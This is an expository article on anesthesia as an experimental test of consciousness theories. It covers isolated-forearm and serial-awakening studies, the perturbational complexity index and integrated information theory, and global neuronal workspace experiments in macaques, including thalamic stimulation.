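# Anesthesia as an experimental test of theories of consciousness

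## What an anesthesia experiment can and cannot show

A person under general anesthesia does not respond to commands and usually remembers nothing of the operation. Neuroscientists use anesthesia to study consciousness, which here means subjective experience of any sort, such as seeing a face, feeling a toothache or dreaming. A theory of consciousness is a claim about what a brain must be doing for any experience to occur. Anesthetics make such claims at least partly testable because a healthy adult in a laboratory can lose consciousness within minutes of a dose and regain it the same afternoon as the drug leaves the body.

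In the simplest design, researchers record brain activity in one volunteer awake, under the drug, and after recovery. The volunteer's anatomy stays the same throughout, so any change in the recording must come from what the brain is doing. The alternative is to study people who have lost consciousness through brain damage. But a patient in a vegetative state differs from a healthy person in the tissue that the injury destroyed, and often in age and medication too, and it is hard to say which difference matters. Anesthetics also leave much of the brain running, which is useful because a drug that silenced everything would not show which activity mattered. *General Anesthesia* (2019), a review from Liège, stresses that anesthetics do not shut the brain down globally.

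The comparison can still mislead because researchers may be wrong about whether the volunteer was unconscious, and because the drug alters many things besides consciousness. Researchers in this field have devoted much of their ingenuity to these two problems.

### The drugs

Neurons inhibit one another largely by releasing the chemical GABA, and excite one another largely by releasing glutamate, which acts on several receptors, including the NMDA receptor. Propofol, a widely used injected anesthetic, and midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, both strengthen GABA's effect at its main receptor. Xenon, a gas, blocks NMDA receptors and opens certain potassium channels, which let positive charge leak out of the neuron and make it harder to excite. Ketamine also blocks NMDA receptors, but it neither strengthens GABA's effect as propofol does nor boosts potassium currents as xenon does (Sarasso,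 Boly and colleagues, 2015, *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*).

Those are only the main actions. According to *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*, xenon and ketamine have modest effects on many other receptors, including the GABA receptor. However, *Role of TREK-1 in Health and Disease*, a review of one of the potassium channels, states that xenon does not strengthen GABA's effect. Dexmedetomidine also comes up often in this research because people on it wake easily. It acts on a receptor for noradrenaline and seems to work through the brain's own sleep-promoting pathways.

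### The two theories

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. The theory measures this as phi (Φ), and more phi means more consciousness. An anesthetic should therefore work either by stopping brain regions from affecting one another (a loss of integration) or by reducing their joint activity to a few stereotyped patterns (a loss of differentiation). *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi, 2008) compares the waking cortex to a die with an enormous number of faces, which anesthesia either breaks into a pile of coins or reduces to a single coin.

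Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed Bernard Baars's idea of a mental workspace into a theory about neurons, the global neuronal workspace theory. On this view, a person is conscious of a piece of information when a network of long-range cortical neurons, densest in the frontal and parietal lobes, takes it up and makes it available across the brain for speech, memory and decisions. The theory's proponents call this sudden, self-sustaining uptake ignition. An anesthetic should prevent ignition, for instance by weakening feedback from frontal to sensory areas, but early sensory processing may continue.

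So both camps expect distant parts of the cortex to stop communicating, and observing this under propofol will not settle which theory is right. Alkire and colleagues, including Tononi, acknowledge that much of the evidence for lost integration fits a workspace as well. Both predictions also concern the level of consciousness (whether someone is conscious, and to what degree) more than its content (what they are conscious of). Drugs may differ in which of these they affect. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* (2017) argues that dexmedetomidine mostly lowers the level, ketamine mostly disorganizes the content, and propofol does both.

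### Unresponsive does not mean unconscious

Anesthesiologists check whether a patient is unconscious by asking them to do something, such as squeeze a hand. Since the first anesthetics in the 1840s, doctors have usually taken a lack of response to mean unconsciousness, but an unresponsive patient may still be conscious. The patient may have no experience at all, may be dreaming with no awareness of the room (disconnected consciousness), or may hear the request and feel the surgery (connected consciousness) but be unable to answer.

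Surgical teams often give a drug that paralyzes the muscles without affecting consciousness, so a patient who doesn't respond may still be conscious. Alkire and colleagues add some less obvious reasons why a conscious patient might not respond. Near the threshold dose, some anesthetics block working memory, so a patient may forget the instruction before acting on it, and low doses of ketamine can take away the motivation to follow commands. Anesthetics also cause profound amnesia at doses far below those that stop people responding, so a patient can be awake during an operation and sincerely deny it the next day.

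Sedation scales do not help much here because they grade behavior. On the Ramsay scale, which Sarasso and colleagues used, a score of 2 means the person is calm and awake, and a 6 means they respond to nothing. The brain monitors used in operating rooms are not much better. The best known, the bispectral index, reduces electrical activity over the forehead to one number, and anesthesiologists generally aim for 40 to 60. In *Isolated forearm technique*, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) cite patients who answered commands with scores in that range, and awake volunteers whose scores fell below 50 after a drug paralyzed their muscles.

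### The isolated forearm

An anesthesiologist can keep one of the patient's hands from being paralyzed by inflating a cuff on the upper arm to above systolic blood pressure before giving the paralyzing drug, so that the drug doesn't reach the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze. Some patients have carried on a conversation in hand signals this way and afterward denied ever being awake.

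In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders and colleagues (2017) tried the technique on 260 adults at six sites in routine practice. They tested patients just after intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube), which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6 percent) responded, and five of them squeezed a second time to signal pain. The responders averaged 39 years old, compared with 51 for the other patients. None of the 253 patients the team questioned after surgery remembered any of the operation.

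The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) summarizes a later study of younger patients by Richard Lennertz and colleagues. They tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals in six countries, again just after intubation. Thirty-seven (11 percent) responded, and about half of those indicated pain. None remembered the commands, though one participant recalled the surgery. Women responded about twice as often as men (13 percent versus 6 percent). Patients who had received anesthetic continuously until intubation responded less often.

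Older studies found much higher response rates. Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8 percent) had responded at some point. Without the 260 patients from Sanders's study, the rate is nearly 44 percent. The pooled figure is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because half of the 34 drug regimens came from caesarean sections, only seven of the studies were randomized trials, and results ranged from none of 68 patients responding in one study to all 12 in another. Sanders and colleagues, however, call their own estimate conservative, because they did not count unclear responses or keep testing through the rest of the operation.

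A squeeze is not perfect proof of awareness either. Lennertz and colleagues also read their patients a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, as one would expect if they understood it, but four responded only to the nonsense, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049). *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* also notes that patients in these studies do not spontaneously move their free hand to alert anyone, as a frightened person presumably would. So some of the squeezes may reflect something short of ordinary wakefulness. Still, a patient who squeezes twice in response to an instruction to do so if in pain has understood a conditional sentence, and it would be strange to record that patient as unconscious. The absence of a squeeze is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than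 a squeeze is of consciousness, since the patient may have failed to hear, to decide or to move.

### Asking people when they wake

The forearm test detects only connected consciousness. To detect dreams, researchers have to wake people and ask whether they were dreaming, preferably immediately and more than once per session. They call this serial awakening.

In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2023), Valli, Radek and colleagues gave 39 healthy young men either propofol or dexmedetomidine in increasing doses. At each dose, the men heard ten sentences and pressed a left or right handle to indicate whether the last word made sense. A man who pressed for none of the ten counted as unresponsive. The researchers then called his name, nudged his shoulder and, if he became responsive, interviewed him while he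 was still receiving the drug. If he became unresponsive again, they repeated the procedure. At the end, they raised the dose by half and interviewed him after recovery.

In 53 of the 76 interviews (69.7 percent), the men reported a specific experience from the unresponsive period. In seven more, they felt strongly that they had experienced something but could not say what. In the remaining 16, they recalled nothing. The team found no difference in recall between the drugs, and the same men gave similar reports after 64.4 percent of 73 awakenings from ordinary non-REM sleep.

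Nearly all of the reported experiences were disconnected from the surroundings. Thirty-three of the 53 reports included dreaming, and 47 included the laboratory in some remembered or distorted form. In one, a man's girlfriend sat beside him on the scanner bed and they discussed holiday plans. Only three reports contained something from the session that the participant could not have anticipated, which the researchers took as a sign of real awareness of the room.

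The method has weaknesses. A brain scan usually delayed the full interview by about seven and a half minutes, and 15 times a man who had just answered "no" to a quick question about dreaming went on to describe experiences of the laboratory. These may have been memories of the minutes after waking. The doses were also light, nearer to sedation than to surgical anesthesia. Sarasso and colleagues anesthetized their volunteers more deeply, to a 6 on the Ramsay scale. The twelve given propofol or xenon reported no experience, while all six given ketamine described long dreams.

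Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all twelve subjects who reported no experience had forgotten one. Valli and colleagues hold that a person who remembers nothing has shown only amnesia for the period, and may or may not have been unconscious. For any single report, Valli and colleagues seem right, because many patients in the forearm studies followed an instruction and then lost all memory of it. Twelve blank reports out of twelve are less likely to be due to forgetting, but no interview can rule it out.

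### Separating the drug from the loss of consciousness

Even if reports were perfectly reliable, a recording under propofol would mix up the loss of consciousness with everything else that propofol does. The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, is a good example. Its metabolism and blood flow drop under most anesthetics around the point where people stop responding, which led some researchers to propose it as a switch for consciousness. But Alkire and colleagues cite people on a sedative dose of sevoflurane, an anesthetic gas, whose relative thalamic metabolism had fallen by 23 percent while they were still awake and responsive. Ketamine raises thalamic metabolism. (That is a weaker counterexample than it looks, since people on ketamine may well be conscious.)

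Comparing drugs can help separate loss of consciousness from a drug's other effects. Propofol and thiopental, a barbiturate, both reduce activity in posterior areas of the cortex at equivalent doses, but only propofol reduces it in the frontal cortex, so the frontal change is probably not what makes people unconscious. Xenon's main actions are quite different from propofol's, so a change that appears under both drugs is unlikely to be specific to drugs that act on GABA receptors. The change could still reflect drowsiness or unresponsiveness. A drug that leaves people unresponsive but dreaming would help distinguish unresponsiveness from unconsciousness, and ketamine looks like one, although researchers dispute what it shows.

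Another remedy is to hold the dose fixed and let the person's state change. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, did this with the same 39 men, measuring blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography. Compared with a drug-free baseline, both drugs suppressed blood flow across frontal, parietal and temporal cortex and in the thalamus, but this pattern was already present in men who were lightly sedated and still pressing the handles. The team then compared scans of the same man unresponsive and roused, during one constant infusion and at nearly the same blood concentration. Most of the cortical suppression disappeared in this comparison, leaving a small network of the thalamus, the front and back of the cingulate cortex on the brain's midline, and the angular gyri in the parietal lobes. Dose alone therefore does not explain the suppression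 in the thalamus.

This worked better for dexmedetomidine than for propofol. Only two of the 13 men roused from propofol became unresponsive again at the same dose, so the researchers had to compare two different doses instead to study the loss of responsiveness.

In 80 percent of the interviews, the men reported having had experiences while unresponsive (a count that includes those who could not say what the experiences were), so the scans mostly compare men who were aware of the room with men who were dreaming or something like it. The network that Scheinin and colleagues call fundamental for human consciousness is therefore a finding about connection to the surroundings. To learn what experience itself requires, researchers would have to compare unresponsive people who were dreaming with unresponsive people who had no experience, at the same dose, and they would have to trust reports of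 no experience to identify the second group. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes serial-awakening studies that have attempted something close to this with scalp recordings. The electrical patterns that went with disconnection partly differed from those that went with an absence of reported experience, but none of the measures of resting brain activity was specific to experience alone.

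## Integrated information theory and the perturbational complexity index

Tononi and his colleagues start from two features that they find in every experience. Each experience is unified, so someone watching a friend talk sees the lips move and hears the voice as parts of a single experience. Each experience is also specific, because it rules out a vast number of others the person might have had. They infer that the part of the brain responsible for experience must be both integrated and differentiated.

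In a generalized seizure, huge areas of cortex fire in step, so they are plainly affecting one another, but they all do much the same thing and the person is unconscious. In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) argue that older brain measures did poorly with individual patients because each captured either the variety of brain activity or its integration, but not both. The bispectral index and various entropy measures track how varied the signal is. Coherence and similar measures track how closely activity in different regions moves together, and some of them go up when people lose consciousness under propofol.

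### Why nobody computes phi for a brain

The most direct test of the theory would be to calculate phi for a person awake and then anesthetized. This would require knowing, for every possible state of the brain's elements, how likely each next state is. The researcher would then have to consider every possible way to cut the system, find the cut that makes the least difference, and measure that difference. Sixty elements that can each be on or off already have more than 10^18 joint states, and a human brain has around 10^11 neurons.

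More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because the value of phi also depends on what counts as an element (a neuron, a patch of cortex), what counts as a state, and how long a time step lasts. According to the theory, the right choices are those that give the highest value, so the researcher would have to search all of them too. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are broadly sympathetic to the approach, but in *Integrated information theory* they conclude that phi is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. They say researchers have so far computed only proxies, which they distinguish from approximations.

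The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the best known of these stand-ins. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and others had been sending magnetic pulses into the cortex of sleeping volunteers since the mid-2000s. In people who had lost consciousness, the response either stayed near the site of the pulse or spread widely in a uniform wave. The theory predicted this, but the researchers had no single number for comparing people, so Casali and colleagues developed the PCI.

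### How PCI works

The procedure has six steps.

1. **Pulse.** A coil against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in a small area of cortex. The researchers repeat this roughly 150 to 250 times.
2. **EEG.** Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the response over the first 300 milliseconds. Averaging the trials cancels out most activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
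3. **Source estimation.** A model of the head lets the researchers work back from the scalp voltages to the currents in the cortex that probably produced them.
4. **Binary matrix.** A statistical test picks out the currents that the pulse evoked. The result is a grid with a row for each cortical source and a column for each moment, containing a 1 wherever there was significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
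5. **Compression.** The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it takes to build up the grid.
6. **Normalization.** The researchers divide that count by the count they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of 1s.

A response is hard to compress only if it reaches many areas and differs among them. A local response leaves most of the grid blank, and a response that spreads uniformly across the cortex makes the rows nearly identical, so both compress well.

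Averaging and thresholding the EEG matter because Lempel-Ziv complexity is highest for random strings, so noise and muscle twitches in the raw signal would raise the score. These steps are supposed to leave only activity that the pulse caused.

The formula is

PCI = c log₂(L) / (L H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the matrix, and H is the source entropy. If p is the fraction of entries that are 1s, then H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 when half the entries are 1s and about 0.29 when only 5 percent are. Without H in the formula, a weak response would score low simply for having few 1s.

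Two strings of 16 digits illustrate how the algorithm counts patterns. It reads each string from the left and ends a pattern as soon as it reaches a sequence that has not yet occurred.

- 0101010101010101 splits into 0 · 1 · 01010101010101. After the first two digits, everything is a copy of what came before, so c = 3.
- 0001101001000101 splits into 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101, so c = 6. (The final 101 has occurred before, but the string runs out there and the leftover piece counts.)

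Putting these into the formula gives 0.75 and 1.57. Neither is a meaningful PCI value, and the second is above the supposed maximum of 1. The normalization becomes exact only as string length approaches infinity, and it converges extremely slowly. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) gives a correction term for binary strings that falls to 0.1 only at about 4 × 10^50 digits. Real PCI matrices have far more than 16 digits, but also far fewer than 10^50. Comparing PCI values with one another is therefore safer than reading 0.5 as "half of the maximum complexity."

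### The first results

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 recording sessions in 52 people, including some from earlier experiments. The patients among them had all emerged from coma. Those in a vegetative state were awake but showed only reflexes, while those in a minimally conscious state showed some purposeful behavior, such as following an object with their eyes. The two with locked-in syndrome were fully conscious but could communicate only by moving their eyes.

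| Condition | People | PCI range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol anesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon anesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
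| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Healthy people scored at least 0.44 when awake and at most 0.31 in deep sleep or under anesthesia. The location and strength of the pulse did not significantly affect their scores. One volunteer scored 0.51 awake. In non-REM sleep, the same volunteer scored 0.21 after a weak pulse that produced a small local response, and 0.23 after a strong pulse that set off a wave across much of the cortex. A measure of how far activity spreads would have given very different values for those two responses. Another volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

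Casali and colleagues counted anesthetized volunteers as unconscious because they no longer responded to mild prodding, so the anesthesia data did not show whether PCI tracked consciousness or only responsiveness. They acknowledged this limitation and proposed ketamine as a test.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Sarasso and colleagues ran that test two years later, measuring PCI in their 18 deeply anesthetized volunteers, six per drug.

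Under propofol, mean PCI fell from 0.50 to 0.24. The response faded quickly without leaving the area under the coil, and total evoked activity was about a third of its level in the same people awake. Under xenon, mean PCI fell from 0.47 to 0.17, but the pulse triggered a large slow wave that spread "like an oil spot" over the cortex, producing much the same activity in every area. In the theory's terms, propofol abolished integration, while xenon abolished differentiation. Because the two drugs had opposite effects on the size of the response, a weaker reaction to the pulse cannot easily explain both low scores.

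Ketamine lowered mean PCI only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44, and activity still moved among distant brain areas much as it does in wakefulness. The lowest ketamine score (0.35) was above the highest score under either of the other drugs (0.30). All six ketamine volunteers described dreams that had plots and strong emotions and were unrelated to the laboratory.

This is the best evidence that PCI measures something other than responsiveness, since all 18 people were equally unresponsive. It depends on accepting what people say when they wake, and one xenon volunteer had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking. It also comes from six people on one unusual drug, so it would be valuable to test a second drug that leaves unresponsive people dreaming. Dexmedetomidine is an obvious candidate because unresponsive volunteers on it often report experiences. If PCI tracks experience,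 it should stay fairly high in most of these people. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)* (2025), the protocol for a pilot trial, lists the drug's effect on complexity as unknown. It cites only one earlier human study that combined the drug with TMS-EEG, in which the response to frontal stimulation grew and the response to parietal stimulation stayed the same.

### Setting a cutoff

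Doctors need a threshold to use PCI on a patient who cannot communicate. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues set one in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The group included healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients, in states ranging from wakefulness to dreaming to unconsciousness. In this group, a cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

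The researchers chose the cutoff to fit those same 150 people, so that perfect score is weaker evidence of PCI's accuracy than results from new patients. Among the patients they tested next, 36 of the 38 in a minimally conscious state (94.7 percent) scored above the cutoff. This shows that PCI rarely misses consciousness in a new group, but measuring how often it wrongly indicates consciousness would require a new group of people known to be unconscious.

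Nine of the 43 vegetative patients scored above the PCI cutoff. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these patients may be conscious but unable to show it, though they could also be false positives. The ketamine result makes the first explanation more plausible, but it came from healthy brains rather than damaged ones, and PCI alone can't establish which explanation is correct.

### Phi in fruit flies

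*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* (Leung, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing phi itself. The recordings came from 13 fruit flies, each with a row of electrodes running from the eye to the center of the brain. The flies moved their legs in response to puffs of air, stopped responding under the anesthetic gas isoflurane, and responded again when the gas was gone.

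The electrodes yielded 15 signals. At every moment, the researchers marked each signal as on if it was above its median and off if it was below. They then took four signals at a time, tabulated how often each signal was on four milliseconds after each of the 16 joint states, and calculated phi from the table. They did this for all 1,365 possible sets of four. Larger sets would have taken too long to compute. Phi fell under isoflurane on average, and the drop was significant in 12 of the 13 flies.

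The result could have contradicted integrated information theory and did not, but the test was not demanding. Leung and colleagues expected the gas to reduce information that depended on several signals together the most, since anesthetics disrupt long-range communication. But the values for single signals fell by the largest proportion, and they distinguished awake flies from anesthetized ones about as well as phi did. The theory also requires putting the brain into each state, whereas the researchers only observed its spontaneous activity, and nobody knows whether flies are conscious. By Barrett and colleagues' standard, a phi value calculated from four thresholded voltages in a brain of about 100,000 neurons would still be a proxy.

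### Does PCI support integrated information theory?

PCI comes from integrated information theory and works well, but its success does not show that the theory is right, because PCI and phi are quite different quantities. Phi depends on what a system would do from every state it could be in, and on how much its behavior would change if it were cut at its weakest point. PCI measures how hard it is to compress the system's average response to a pulse. A system could in principle score high on one and low on the other.

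Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered*, a commentary on the 2013 study, describes how an electrical circuit could get a high PCI score. A magnetic pulse induces currents in any conducting material, so an engineer could tune a network of resistors, capacitors and inductors to respond over a few hundred milliseconds in a pattern that is hard to compress. The example is a good reason not to treat PCI as a universal measure of consciousness. It is a weaker objection to using PCI on people, because human brains are far more like one another than like a circuit, and the cutoff comes from people who could report their experiences.

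A more serious problem for the theory is that rival theories also predict a fall in complexity. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a pulse should produce a widespread and varied response only while the workspace is functioning. Barrett and colleagues regard the PCI results as encouraging for integrated information theory but not as a strong test of its distinctive claims, and think that workspace theory arguably explains them too.

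They also distinguish two versions of integrated information theory. In the strong version, consciousness is identical to integrated information, in brains or anything else. The weak version is only the claim that measures of integration and differentiation help explain differences between conscious and unconscious states in particular experiments. PCI gives real support to the weak version but little to the strong version, beyond the fact that the theory helped inspire it. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone inventing PCI without some form of the theory.

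### Predicting PCI without a pulse

Other researchers have found that ordinary resting EEG can provide much of the information that PCI does. *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness and perturbational complexity* (Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) examined how close the brain was to criticality. A network is at criticality when each burst of activity sets off, on average, exactly one more. If it sets off fewer, activity soon dies out, and if it sets off more, activity spreads through the whole network. At criticality, cascades of every size occur, and theory predicts that responses to a disturbance will be at their most complex.

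A reanalysis of resting EEG from 15 of Sarasso's 18 volunteers found that propofol and xenon moved the brain away from criticality, while ketamine left it close to where it had been in wakefulness. A model trained on 14 volunteers at a time then predicted the remaining person's PCI from resting EEG alone, with an average error of 0.065. A PCI cutoff of 0.35 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states using either the measured or the predicted scores.

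Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because PCI scores in this experiment fall into a high cluster and a low one, and a model that could only tell the clusters apart would already predict the scores fairly well. Criticality also doesn't fully explain the xenon response. Maschke and colleagues expected xenon to push the brain past the critical point, which would account for the huge uniform wave, but xenon moved the brain in the same direction as propofol.

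Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, found a similar result in a computer model of 84 connected brain regions. They varied how strongly the regions influenced one another. A simulated pulse added the most complexity at about the strength where the model's spontaneous activity was most "fluid," meaning that the pattern of correlations between regions kept changing. In real EEG, fluidity and PCI both separated people who later reported an experience from people who didn't with 100 percent accuracy. Fluidity was the only one of the four resting measures they tried that did so. Another measure, which counted the distinct patterns of activity in the recording, mostly tracked whether someone had been given a drug, and grouped ketamine with propofol and xenon.

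The EEG came from the same 15 people as in Maschke and colleagues' study, five per drug, so neither study independently confirms the other. Researchers are publishing new analyses faster than they are collecting data from new anesthetized volunteers. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), which relates conscious states to how far brain activity is from equilibrium, also takes its PCI values from earlier work.

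Defenders of PCI argue that the pulse is necessary even if resting EEG carries the same information, because only a perturbation reveals causes. In an example from Leung and colleagues, two flies see the same flashing light, so activity in one fly's brain predicts activity in the other's. A calculation based on observation alone could treat the two brains as one integrated system, but stimulating one fly at a time would show that they are separate. Activity in two areas of one brain can likewise rise and fall together because the thalamus drives both, even if neither area affects the other. Integrated information theory is about causal power, so its supporters can reasonably insist on a measure that perturbs the brain.

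The reply is sound but limited. In healthy people under anesthesia, resting activity and causal structure probably change together, which would explain why one predicts the other so well. Brain injury could change one without the other. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), an international expert review, reports that PCI detects consciousness equally well regardless of the background EEG, and concludes that the pulse adds information. Maschke and colleagues agree that resting measures can't show which regions a pulse reached, and leave open whether their method would work in patients.

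The same reply also limits how far PCI can support the theory. If causal power has to be measured by intervening, then phi requires putting the brain into every possible state, while PCI involves stimulating one place at a time. PCI can still show that conscious brains have richer causal interactions than unconscious ones, but most theories would accept that. To favor integrated information theory in particular, an experiment has to separate complexity from something a rival theory considers essential. Ketamine may do this, because it appears to weaken feedback from the front of the brain while leaving PCI high.

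## The global neuronal workspace and where the two theories part

In global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness depends on feedback from the front of the brain. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), co-written by the theory's founders, Dehaene and Changeux, describes the proposed mechanism. A sight or sound first sends a brief wave of activity up through the sensory areas. If the wave is strong enough when it reaches the workspace neurons, they send signals back down that amplify their own input, and the whole network ignites and holds the information. Otherwise, the wave fades. In the paper's simulations, the upward wave depends on AMPA receptors, a fast type of glutamate receptor, while the returning signals depend on the slower NMDA receptors.

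Some of the best evidence for ignition comes from awake monkeys that had to report faint visual stimuli. The review describes an experiment by van Vugt and colleagues in which stimuli the monkeys missed could still produce strong activity in the visual cortex. Only the stimuli they reported set off strong, sustained activity in the frontal cortex. The same frontal activity appeared when a monkey reported a stimulus that was not there.

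An anesthetic should therefore spare roughly the first 200 milliseconds of the response to a sound and abolish what comes later. Clinicians see roughly this pattern, with early electrical responses to stimulation surviving anesthesia much better than late ones. Mashour and colleagues mostly use "consciousness" to mean conscious access, in which information is available for memory, speech and decisions, and they doubt that experience is anything further. Integrated information theory is about experience itself. Some of the disagreement below arises because the two theories are meant to explain different things.

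### Unexpected sounds

Researchers can test for the early and late responses with short sequences of tones. In AAAAB, the last tone is a "local oddball" because it differs from the four before it. If an animal hears AAAAB many times and then AAAAA, the new sequence is a "global oddball," which the animal can detect only by remembering the earlier sequences. According to Mashour and colleagues, the brain's response to local oddballs can persist in sleep and even coma, but its response to global oddballs appears only in conscious people.

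In a 2024 experiment, Yihan Sophy Xiong, André Bastos, Earl Miller and colleagues played such sequences to two macaques before and during propofol anesthesia (MIT News, *How sensory prediction changes under anesthesia tells us how conscious cognition works*). They recorded hundreds of neurons in a sensory area near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and in the frontal eye fields, a higher area. Under propofol, neurons in the sensory area still fired more at a local oddball, but those in the frontal eye fields no longer did. Software that had identified global oddballs from frontal activity in the awake animals could no longer reliably detect either kind of oddball from that activity, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How Conscious Thought Fades Under Anesthesia*. Tauber, Brincat and colleagues, from the same laboratory, also found that propofol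 interrupts the passage of sound signals from auditory to higher cortex (*Propofol-mediated Unconsciousness Disrupts Progression of Sensory Signals through the Cortical Hierarchy*, 2024).

The workspace theory predicts this, but frontal neurons may fail to signal an oddball simply because propofol has nearly silenced them. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) found that cortical neurons in macaques fired six to eight times per second on average when the animals were awake, and 0.2 to 0.5 times per second in the first half hour of propofol. The proportional drop was largest in frontal areas and smallest in auditory cortex.

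Xiong's team also found that the sensory area responded more strongly to oddballs under propofol than in wakefulness, with stronger firing even more than 200 milliseconds after the tone. Neither theory obviously requires this result. It suggests that late activity in sensory cortex is not enough for consciousness. Workspace theorists can say that the activity never reached the workspace. Defenders of integrated information theory can say that more firing does not mean more integration, and can point to the same experiment's finding that propofol weakened the coordination between neurons' firing and the surrounding electrical rhythms, both within and between areas.

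### Three drugs in macaques

If animals become unconscious because they lose the workspace, anesthetics with different chemical actions should all disrupt it. Uhrig, Sitt and colleagues (2018), in *Resting-state Dynamics as a Cortical Signature of Anesthesia in Monkeys*, looked for a common effect of propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine. They scanned five macaques with functional MRI, three in each condition, in 157 runs of 20 minutes each.

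They divided the cortex into 82 regions and calculated how activity in every pair of regions rose and fell together over windows of 84 seconds. An algorithm sorted the patterns into seven types, which the researchers ranked from 1 to 7 by how closely they matched the map of physical nerve connections between the regions. A high rank means that activity mostly follows the wiring, while a low rank means that activity is coordinated across regions in ways that could not be predicted from the wiring alone.

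| Condition | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Awake | 3.58 |
| Moderate sevoflurane | 5.10 |
| Deep sevoflurane | 5.81 |
| Ketamine | 6.10 |
| Moderate propofol | 6.15 |
| Deep propofol | 6.16 |

Brain activity in the awake monkeys moved among many patterns of correlation between regions, while in the anesthetized monkeys it stayed mostly in the patterns closest to the brain's anatomical connections. In the pattern that dominated under anesthesia, correlations among the workspace regions were very low. Mashour and colleagues infer that the workspace may be a common target of general anesthetics.

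The drop in variety is striking, but it may not mark the loss of consciousness. Moderate propofol raised the rank as much as deep propofol, although the monkeys stopped responding to all stimuli only at the deeper level. No monkey took part in all four conditions, and only one was scanned both awake and on ketamine, so differences between animals could account for some of the results. The researchers also gave a muscle-blocking drug in the ketamine and moderate propofol sessions. Most importantly, the monkeys could not say whether they had been dreaming.

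### Waking monkeys through the thalamus

Electrical stimulation can change an animal's state without changing the drug. Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, kept two macaques anesthetized with isoflurane or propofol and stimulated the thalamus in 261 blocks. When the electrodes were near the center of the central lateral nucleus, a small region of the thalamus, 50 pulses per second could make the monkeys open their eyes, blink and reach with their arms. These signs of waking mostly faded soon after the current stopped. Stimulation at 2, 10 or 200 pulses per second did not reliably rouse the monkeys. Of the 50-per-second trials, many of them at less suitable sites, 55 reached the researchers' threshold for arousal and 171 did not.

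Successful stimulation strengthened communication between the frontal and parietal areas in both directions. The recovered feedback ran from the deep layers of frontal cortex to the superficial layers of parietal cortex, the usual route for long-distance feedback. The same group later described stimulation of this nucleus that lowers consciousness instead, in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* (2022).

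Two other groups woke macaques from propofol in similar ways. Bastos and colleagues stimulated two monkeys over 22 sessions and reversed the main electrical signs of anesthesia, including the slow waves of about one per second. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues, 2022) reports that stimulating the central thalamus also increased activity in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. On the study's 11-point arousal scale, two monkeys scored 11 when awake and 0 under propofol, then rose to 3 with weak stimulation and 9 with strong. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus left the score at 0.

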